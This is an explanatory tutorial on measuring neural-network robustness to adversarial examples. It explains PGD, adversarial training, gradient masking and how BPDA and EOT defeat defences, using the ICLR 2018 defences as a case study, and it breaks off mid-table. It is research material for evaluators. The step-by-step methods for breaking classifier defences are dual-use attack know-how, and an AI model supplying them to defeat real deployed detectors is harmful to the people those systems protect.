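# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of neural networks without being misled by gradient masking

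## What a robustness evaluation measures

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. It can label ordinary test images very well and still fail on images altered too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that the network gives a wrong answer. According to NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, researchers had shown by 2004 that adversarial examples existed for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a way to construct them for neural networks by following gradients.

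A robustness evaluation estimates how often a network still answers correctly when an attacker makes the worst change possible within set limits. Random testing is a poor tool for this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

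NIST calls the whole activity an evasion attack, meaning that the attacker alters inputs after training and leaves the network itself unchanged. For classifiers, the settled vocabulary is that of the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which is the latest final version. Its successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), was released as an initial public draft on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December, so its wording may still change. NIST (2026) describes the draft as mainly about attacks on agentic systems, with terminology consistent with the existing literature, and its keywords still include "evasion".

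### The threat model

A threat model is the set of stated limits on an attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They regard it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "benign" for a piece of malware. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing defences usually test untargeted attacks, since a network that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted one.

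A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, sometimes just the top label, and may be limited to a certain number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation based on Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but not vice versa.

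Capabilities usually come down to a norm and a budget. If $\delta$ is the perturbation, the list of changes to each pixel value, the two common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) explains that the L2 norm stays small under many tiny changes and grows with one big change, whereas the L-infinity norm caps the change to each pixel and lets any number of pixels change. The budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest norm allowed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Moving all of them by 8 steps gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, so a claim in one norm does not carry over to the other at the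 same number. A fair attack keeps to the norm of the claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to an L2 norm of 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

The budget also has to be small enough that changes within it don't alter an image's correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. That result reflected a weak attack, because an attacker who can move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck.

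Real attackers do not keep their changes within a norm bound. NIST reports that Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited, but defend robustness under them as a necessary condition, arguing that a network that fails under tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. That seems a fair reason to run the test, though passing it gives little assurance that a network will withstand realistic attacks.

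### The worst case inside the budget

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so it is negative when the network is wrong. To turn logits into probabilities, the network exponentiates them and divides each exponential by their sum. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$, so the loss rises as $p_y$ falls.

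For example, a toy network with two input pixels and two classes might have logits $z_A=4x_1$ and $z_B=6x_2+0.5$. For the input $(0.50,\,0.20)$, which belongs to class A, the logits are 2.0 and 1.7, so the network classifies it correctly with a margin of only 0.3. The probability of A is 0.57 and the loss is about 0.55.

Robustness at an input $x$ is a question about the highest loss anywhere in the allowed region:

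$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Robust accuracy asks the same question of the margin. It is the share of test inputs whose margin stays positive at every point of the region.

The exact answer is easy to compute for the toy network because its logits are linear. The worst perturbation lowers $x_1$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises $x_2$ by $\varepsilon$, which reduces the margin by $10\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the margin falls from 0.3 to −0.7. In a deep network, the most harmful direction changes from point to point, and the loss has many separate peaks. The L-infinity region around one CIFAR-10 image is a box with $2^{3072}$ corners, and the worst point need not be a corner. According to Carlini and colleagues, exact computation is usually intractable. Some methods produce certificates, which are proofs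 that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, but these methods often fail even on networks of modest size.

So evaluators run attacks, which check only a few points of the region. Finding a point that the network misclassifies proves that it is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. The surviving images therefore include every truly robust image and possibly some fragile ones, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value for the images tested.

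To show that a model is robust, a defender has to establish that no perturbation fools it, whereas an attacker needs to find only one that does. Carlini and colleagues call the defender's task a negative goal. Failed attacks are only indirect evidence of robustness, and past results suggest treating them with caution. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks designed for them, and defeated all thirteen.

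### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity budget its update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The attack starts at a random point in the allowed region. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel that has left the region back to its edge. (Despite the name, the attack climbs; it descends on the negative of the loss.)

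In the toy network, with a budget of 0.10, the first pixel may lie between 0.40 and 0.60 and the second between 0.10 and 0.30. Suppose the random start is $(0.53,\,0.26)$, where the margin is 0.06. The gradient of the loss there is about $(-1.94,\,2.91)$, so its sign is $(-1,\,+1)$. A step of $\alpha=0.06$ leads to $(0.47,\,0.32)$. The second pixel now exceeds its upper bound, so the projection clips it to 0.30. At $(0.47,\,0.30)$ the logits are 1.88 and 2.30, the margin is −0.42, and the network outputs B. One step has produced an adversarial example, but the worst one is at the corner $(0.40,\,0.30)$.

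For an L2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs, and the projection moves a point outside the ball straight back towards the original image. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single signed step of the full budget from the original image.

Some evidence suggests that PGD gets close to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many distinct peaks with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that there might be isolated, much higher peaks that gradient methods would not find. This argument assumes that the gradients are informative. Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients do not help to find them, so PGD can fail from every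 starting point and the network will look robust.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defence researchers usually compare others against. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current network, keeps the correct labels, and updates the parameters on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. Formally, it minimises the average of the maximum above over $\theta$. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so each update took roughly eight gradient computations instead of one. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, which for their architecture fell from 95.2% with normal training to 87.3%. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most robust models in each track were still between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the median ordinary model. NIST nonetheless counts adversarial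 training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient.

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network also shows how much a robustness figure depends on the attack used to measure it. Every row below describes the same network at the same budget.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separate adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
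| FGSM, computed on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, computed on the network itself | 45.8% |

An evaluator who stopped at the second row would have reported a nearly invulnerable classifier. The last row is the best estimate only because it is the lowest, and a stronger attack could lower it again. When the first attack is already strong, a stronger one may lower the estimate only slightly. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports 55.92% accuracy for one type of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under 40 steps of PGD and 55.19% under AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks that serves as a standard minimum test. The spread over three training runs was about 0.2 points, so the 0.73-point drop is probably more than noise.

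Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a good deal since 2017. *Auto-ART* (2026) drew ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at the 8/255 budget. *Auto-ART* labels the most robust model state of the art, but it appears to be the model by Wang and colleagues that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists fifth on the leaderboard. The latter paper lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first.

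### Two ways to report the result

The figures so far are accuracies at a fixed budget. An evaluation can instead find the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image and report the median over the test set. Attacks built for this, called minimum-norm attacks, have no fixed budget and balance the size of the perturbation against its effect. In the toy network, the two logits tie at an L-infinity perturbation of 0.03, which is the margin of 0.3 divided by the 10 units of margin lost per unit of budget, and anything larger can cause an error. Like the accuracies, the median an attack produces is an upper estimate, since a better attack may find smaller perturbations.

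Accuracy at 8/255 and the median smallest perturbation can both be read from a curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. The first is the curve's height at 8/255, and the second is the budget at which the curve falls to 50%, provided that images the network misclassifies without any perturbation count as distance zero. The two measures can rank networks differently. Suppose that on five images the smallest perturbations, in units of 1/255, are 5, 9, 9, 9 and 10 for one network and 1, 4, 14, 20 and 30 for another. At a budget of 8/255 the first network has 80% robust accuracy and the second has 60%, but their medians are 9 and 14. Which network is better depends on whether the threat model includes a specific budget. The median is more practical than the mean because images on which the attack fails have no measured distance to include in an average.

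Robust accuracy is a fraction of all test images, including those the network misclassifies without any attack, while attack success rate is usually a fraction of only the images it classified correctly before the attack. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) starts from the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, of which one adversarially trained model classifies 8,706 correctly. If 5,000 of those were still classified correctly under attack, the robust accuracy would be 50% and the attack success rate 43% (3,706 of 8,706).

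### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so measured robust accuracy has sampling error in addition to any error from a weak attack. For a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% confidence interval is about $\pm1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% robust accuracy, this is ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±1.0 for 10,000.

Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators may test on fewer images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images and also reduces the number of attack steps. With that many images, the confidence interval for an accuracy of 50% would be about 2 points either way. The paper's accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's, which could be due to a slightly easy subset or to the weaker attack. Sampling error can raise or lower the measured accuracy, and it shrinks as the sample grows, but a weak attack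 inflates the accuracy however many images it runs on.

A comparison between two networks is more precise when both are tested on the same images, because only the images on which they disagree contribute to the error. Suppose two networks differ on 60 of 1,000 images, with one correct on 40 of those and the other correct on the remaining 20. The gap is 2.0 points, with an interval of about 1.5 points either way. The interval would be about 4.4 points either way if each network were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images and accuracies were near 50%, which is too wide to tell the networks apart.

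## How gradients become useless, and the repair for each cause

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the most similar training image. Its output is constant over whole regions of the input space and jumps at their borders, so an attacker has no slope to follow. The attacker can still build a smoothed version of the classifier and attack that, because examples that fool the smoothed version often fool the original.

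They showed the same thing for defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks a network's gradients near the training images. FGSM failed when they computed it on the distilled network. They then trained a substitute, an ordinary network fitted to the distilled network's output labels, and computed FGSM on that. The resulting images fooled the distilled network at every distillation setting they tried, so distillation had hidden the direction towards the adversarial examples without removing them.

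Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, defines gradient masking broadly. The gradient may be too small, too noisy or pointed the wrong way, and the defender need not have intended it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, rather than masking that a network acquires during training. They found three causes (missing or wrong derivatives, randomness, and very long computations) and a way to attack despite each.

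### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A gradient is shattered when it is nonexistent or incorrect, usually because some operation in the defence is not differentiable. Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose a defender puts a step $g$ in front of the toy network $f$ that rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, in the hope that small perturbations will disappear. By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker needs is

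$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(f(u),y)\big|_{u=g(x)},$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. Rounding is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere and the whole product is zero too. PGD takes the sign of zero and never leaves its starting point. But the worst corner of the allowed region, $(0.40,\,0.30)$, rounds to itself and still has a margin of −0.7.

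The repair is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Many defences that clean up an image have the property that $g(x)\approx x$, since they would otherwise ruin accuracy on ordinary images. The derivative of $g$ should then be roughly that of the identity function, whose matrix of derivatives is $I$. Putting $I$ in place of $J_g$ gives

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)\approx\nabla_u L(f(u),y)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

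The attacker runs the defence, computes the network's gradient at the defence's output, and applies the step to the unrounded pixels. In the toy network, suppose the attack starts at $(0.52,\,0.22)$, which rounds to $(0.5,\,0.2)$ and has a margin of 0.3. The gradient at the rounded point is about $(-1.70,\,2.55)$, so its sign is $(-1,\,+1)$. A step of 0.06 leads to $(0.46,\,0.28)$, which rounds to $(0.5,\,0.3)$. The logits there are 2.0 and 2.3, so the defended network is wrong. If the step had been too small to change the rounded values, the next step would have added to it, because the attack keeps the unrounded pixels between steps.

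The stand-in belongs only on the backward pass. If the attacker also dropped the rounding on the forward pass, the attack would target the undefended network. For example, the undefended network misclassifies the point $(0.46,\,0.24)$, with logits of 1.84 and 1.94, but the defence rounds the point to $(0.5,\,0.2)$, which is classified correctly. An attack that skipped the rounding could stop there and wrongly count a success. It would also compute its gradients at unrounded points, which never reach the network when the defence is in place. Athalye and colleagues tried using the stand-in on both passes and found the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

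The identity works only if the component roughly preserves its input. In the general form of BPDA, the non-differentiable component can be any layer, and the attacker looks for a differentiable function $s$ that approximates it. Write $a(x)$ for the activations that enter the layer, $g$ for the layer itself and $r$ for the rest of the network. Then

$$\nabla_x L\approx J_a(x)^{\top}\,J_s(a(x))^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(r(v),y)\big|_{v=g(a(x))}.$$

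The true layer $g$ determines where the attacker evaluates the last factor, while $s$ contributes only its derivative.

Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, needs this general form. It replaces each colour value with a list of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/10$, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The identity cannot approximate this encoding, because the encoding turns one number into ten. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each jump with a ramp, $s_k(x)=\min(\max(x-k/10,\,0),\,1)$, which has slope 1 for the six entries below 0.66 and slope 0 for the other four. The gradient for the pixel is then the sum of the gradients at the first six entries. This approximation is crude, since it has no slope at the seventh entry, which is the next one a brighter pixel would switch on, but it was good enough to break the defence. On CIFAR-10,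 the attack that Buckman and colleagues had designed for the discrete values left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA left 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full one.

Buckman and colleagues also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, probably because the training had used the weaker attack and so had not included strong adversarial examples.

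An attacker can also train the stand-in. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked detectors that look for defects in photographs of industrial products. Such a detector cuts a photograph into patches and measures how far each patch lies from its nearest neighbour in a small bank of patches from normal products. Small perturbations change which neighbour is nearest, which makes the gradient very noisy. Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distance, and its predictions had a rank correlation above 0.85 with the true distances. On one benchmark, with four reference images, PGD through this network cut the undefended detector's AUROC from 97.5% to 25.8%. (AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random defective image above a random normal one, so below 50% the ranking is reversed.) Their attack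 also used the predicted distances on the forward pass. This probably made little difference, because the distance is the last thing the detector computes for each patch and their loss is a plain difference between average distances, so using the true values would not have changed the gradient.

How accurate the stand-in must be has to be tested. Athalye and colleagues found that slightly inaccurate gradients still work when the errors average out over many steps. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which tests a defence that cleans images before classifying them, runs BPDA for both 20 and 200 steps because the identity is only an approximation. A further drop in accuracy between 20 and 200 steps would show that 20 were too few.

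### Random defences and EOT

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify an image, such as resizing it by a random amount or switching off random neurons. One gradient then describes one draw of the randomness, and the next draw may call for a different perturbation. What the attacker wants is a perturbation that works on average over the draws. If $t$ is a random transformation from a distribution $T$, the objective is the expected loss, and its gradient is

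$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y).$$

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients because the distribution $T$ is the same for every $x$. At each step, the attacker draws $k$ transformations, computes a gradient through each, and uses the mean gradient to update the input. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

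Suppose a pixel's gradient is +1 on 60% of draws and −1 on the other 40%. The attack should brighten the pixel, but a single draw gives the wrong sign 40% of the time. The mean of 20 draws has the wrong sign about 13% of the time and is exactly zero about 12% of the time. With 100 draws, the mean has the wrong sign less than 2% of the time. The typical error in the mean is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

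Taking several samples at each step multiplies the computation. An attack with 100 steps and 20 samples per step needs 2,000 gradient computations per image, while plain PGD needs 100. For 1,000 test images, that is two million, and each additional random start adds another two million.

The attack should also draw fresh samples at each step. Xie and colleagues defended a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually in 1,000 classes, by enlarging each image to a random size and padding it at a random position. There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack optimised against a small, fixed set of these and left 32.8% accuracy. EOT only has to sample from the combinations, so it is feasible even though Xie and colleagues called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack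 had overfitted to its fixed set. With fresh samples they reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

A robustness figure for any random defence means little without that counting rule. If an image is misclassified on half of all draws, chance decides whether a single test shows it as robust or broken. An evaluator who lets the attacker retry until something works will also get a lower accuracy than one who requires ten misclassifications in a row.

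Averaging removes only noise. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes this point about a defence that shifts the direction an attacker infers from the network's outputs. If the shift is the same every time, it remains in full in the average of many outputs. EOT also has no effect on a deterministic defence, because all $k$ gradients are identical. Attacking a defence that is both random and non-differentiable requires both EOT and BPDA, with each sample using the real defence in the forward pass and the stand-in in the backward pass.

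### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a long loop before classifying, for example by repeatedly adjusting the image until it resembles the training data. An attacker can usually differentiate through such a loop, but the chain rule multiplies together one matrix of derivatives for every iteration, so the gradient can become too small or too large to be much use to an attack. Over 100 iterations, a gradient scaled by 0.9 each time shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, while one scaled by 1.1 grows to nearly 14,000 times its original size.

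Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop with a change of variable. Let $g$ be the loop and $f$ the classifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves alone, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$ for every $z$. With $x=h(z)$,

$$f(g(x))=f(g(h(z)))=f(h(z)).$$

The loop has dropped out. The attacker searches over $z$, differentiates through $h$ once, and hands over $x=h(z)$ as the adversarial image.

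Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, is a natural target for this method. It uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into an image resembling the training data. To classify an image, Defense-GAN runs gradient descent to find the $z$ whose generated image is closest to it, and classifies the generated image instead. The obvious choice of $h$ is therefore $G$ itself. Athalye and colleagues minimised

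$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z)),$$

where $x$ is now the original image, $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. They ran 50,000 steps per image, which took under a minute. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs for every input. The average perturbation was 0.0027 on their per-pixel L2 scale, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. So restricting inputs to images that the generator can produce gives little protection. Distance is only a penalty in this objective, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to check afterwards that each image lies inside it.

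However, this attack did not break Defense-GAN as implemented. The imperfect descent loop often returns a different image when given one that the generator produced, so the condition $g(h(z))=h(z)$ fails and the perturbation is lost. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded on only 45% of images. The remaining 55% is hard to call robustness, because a better version of the same loop would be easier to break.

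PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, also moves images towards the training data through a long computation, but it can be attacked without a change of variable. Its developers had dismissed attacks through the whole defence because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA replaces the long computation with the identity on the backward pass, and it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

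### The ICLR 2018 defences

These attacks come from a single case study. Nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a certificate. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under its own threat model and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

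| Defence | Data and budget | Cause of masking | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | Shattered, partly random | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | Random | EOT | 0% |
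| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | Random | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 0.005 | Vanishing | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | None found | Iterative gradient attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | None found | Iterative gradient attack | 15% |

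The rows are not directly comparable, because the datasets differ in difficulty and the ImageNet attacks had to produce a particular wrong label. Among the CIFAR-10 rows at 0.031, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured, and no other defense kept more than 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust. Cascade adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples from a previously trained network, was tested at a smaller budget, where plain adversarial training keeps over 70%. The cascade version's accuracy was low, but its developers had already run a strong attack and reported roughly the same figure.

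Attacks on input transformations show how the repairs combine. Guo and colleagues proposed five of these defences and reported accuracy above 60% for the strongest. Cropping and rescaling is random but differentiable, so EOT alone was enough to attack it. JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels are deterministic but not differentiable, so the attack on each used BPDA with the identity function. The other two rebuild the image, either from a random subset of its pixels or from patches of clean images, and attacking them required both EOT and BPDA.

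The rows for local intrinsic dimensionality and stochastic activation pruning need qualification. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed, and Ma and colleagues had proposed it for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence. It is differentiable, but its gradient treats the current nearest neighbours as fixed, so it becomes a poor guide once the neighbours change. Athalye and colleagues ignored the measure instead of repairing its gradient, and generated images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. A detector based on the measure passed 97% of these as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images. For stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, a 2020 erratum by Dhillon and Carlini reported that a flaw in the reimplementation had weakened the defence, but a corrected attack still broke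 it.

All seven defenses had passed some kind of test. The evaluation of stochastic activation pruning, for instance, used a single gradient step computed from one draw of the randomness. The original paper on thermometer encoding already contained evidence of gradient masking. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

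### BPDA and EOT in recent evaluations

By 2025 and 2026, defence papers were routinely running BPDA and EOT on their own methods. The defences being attacked have changed more than the attack method. *LogiC-Diff* (2026) concerns AI components in physical control systems and includes a step that repairs outputs to satisfy a logical specification. The attack runs the real repair in the forward pass and treats it as the identity in the backward pass, using 20 attack steps with 20 samples each, or 400 gradients per input. *TARO* (2026), an image-cleaning defence, uses 50 attack steps with 15 samples each, or 750 gradients. Both settings are modest, and neither shows by itself that the attack has converged, which would take a longer run with more samples.

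Many such evaluations treat the entire defence as the identity, which is convenient but discards information when parts of the defence are differentiable. *SmoothShift* (2026), which presents a defence for models that answer questions about images, uses an attack of this kind to compare its defence with others. It also tries a more careful attack that uses exact gradients through every differentiable operation, approximates only one hard selection step, and averages over fresh random settings. This attack partly gets past the defence. An evaluator who has time for only one BPDA attack should probably build the more careful kind.

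The evaluator also chooses what the attacker knows about the randomness. *PurSAMERE* runs one attack in which the attacker knows the random seed, which makes the defence deterministic and EOT unnecessary, and another that averages over independent runs. The second fits most threat models better, since a deployed system can keep its seed secret. The first is useful for checking whether the defence's robustness depends entirely on that secrecy.

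Computing time can determine which defences get tested. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) attacks a defence that first judges whether a recording looks suspicious and then cleans it, and every EOT sample requires a full run of that pipeline. The evaluation leaves out one competing defence because each pass through it takes three runs of a diffusion model, a slow type of generative network. The omission is understandable, but it provides no evidence that the defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

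Combining BPDA with EOT does not guarantee a strong attack. Khan and Krawczyk used BPDA with ten EOT samples per step to attack their own defence, which shifts the image by random amounts and then corrects the network's internal features. They compared this attack with ordinary 20-step PGD on three benchmarks, measuring how well the detector flags defective images and how well it locates the defects. The combined attack did more damage than PGD on three of the six measures, including a drop from 76.2% to 67.1% AUROC on one benchmark. On the other three it did less damage, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. Single-step FGSM also beat 20-step PGD on one measure. They conclude that the defence's robustness is not due to obfuscated gradients, but these mixed results seem too weak to support that, because an attacker who takes the defence into account should not do worse than one who doesn't.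 More likely, some of the attacks were well short of full strength.

### Masking that arises in training

To use BPDA or EOT, an evaluator must be able to identify the component that makes the gradient useless. But training can also mask the gradients of an ordinary network that has no rounding, randomness or loops.

The best-known case is adversarial training with a single-step attack such as FGSM, which is used instead of PGD because it takes less computation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that this changes the problem being solved. The training loss is low if the network resists every perturbation in the allowed region, but it is equally low if the network's gradient at each image points in a harmless direction, so that the single step produces a weak perturbation. Training can settle on the second solution, and this can't be detected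 from the training loss.

They examined an ImageNet classifier that another team had trained this way, at a budget of 16/256. Its error on clean images was 22.0%. A single-step attack on the network itself raised the error only to 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary network of the same design. But perturbations computed on a different, undefended network raised it to 36.3%. When they took a random step of half the budget before computing the gradient, the error rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so a first step along the network's gradient helped the attack less than a random one. The gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, but they pointed the wrong way because the loss curved sharply close to each image.

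Researchers now call the sudden onset of this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it still happens. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the FGSM attack used in training kept failing. In a second run with more frequent checkpoints, the cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same batches.

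After the collapse, a weak iterative attack also overestimated the network's robustness. PGD with three steps of 2/255 gave a robust accuracy of 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. An evaluator therefore can't rely on an iterative attack that takes only a few steps.

Training remedies have a mixed record. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their attack with a random first step, and it reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18% against 20-step PGD. *SORA* (2026) cites later work in which random starts prevented the collapse, along with methods that keep gradients aligned across the allowed region. Pan observes that the failure has reappeared in new forms after each fix. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops, which prevented the collapse in every run.

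Training with differential privacy can also mask gradients, even when nobody is trying to defend against adversarial examples. It limits how much any one training example can influence the finished network, usually by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise before updating the weights. An earlier study had found that certain settings seemed to make networks more robust as well as more private. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) tested this on MNIST in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* and concluded that the apparent gain was probably masking.

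In three privately trained networks, most of the gradients across the layers were zero, while the gradient magnitudes at the first dense layer were extremely large. PGD's success rate against these networks levelled off, and neither more steps nor a larger budget raised it. An optimisation attack that also uses gradients needed L2 perturbations of 1.34 to 1.82 to fool them on every image, compared with 1.20 for an ordinary network, so by that measure the private networks were more robust. The boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label, reversed the ranking. Within an L2 budget of 1, it succeeded on 81% to 95% of images for the private networks and on 19% for the ordinary one. The effect depended on the architecture as well as the privacy settings, since PGD's success rate did not level off against a second network design at the settings tested.

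Even multi-step adversarial training can cause gradient masking. TRADES, a popular variant, minimizes the cross-entropy on clean images plus $\beta$ times a measure of how much an attack changes the network's output. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and found that the random seed alone could determine whether masking appeared. A normal run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while an unstable run had 28.7% under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack. The unstable run therefore looked more robust under PGD, although its accuracy under AutoAttack was about half that of the normal run.

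They ran the training ten times at each of several settings and counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The counts below are for CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1.

| $\beta$ | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
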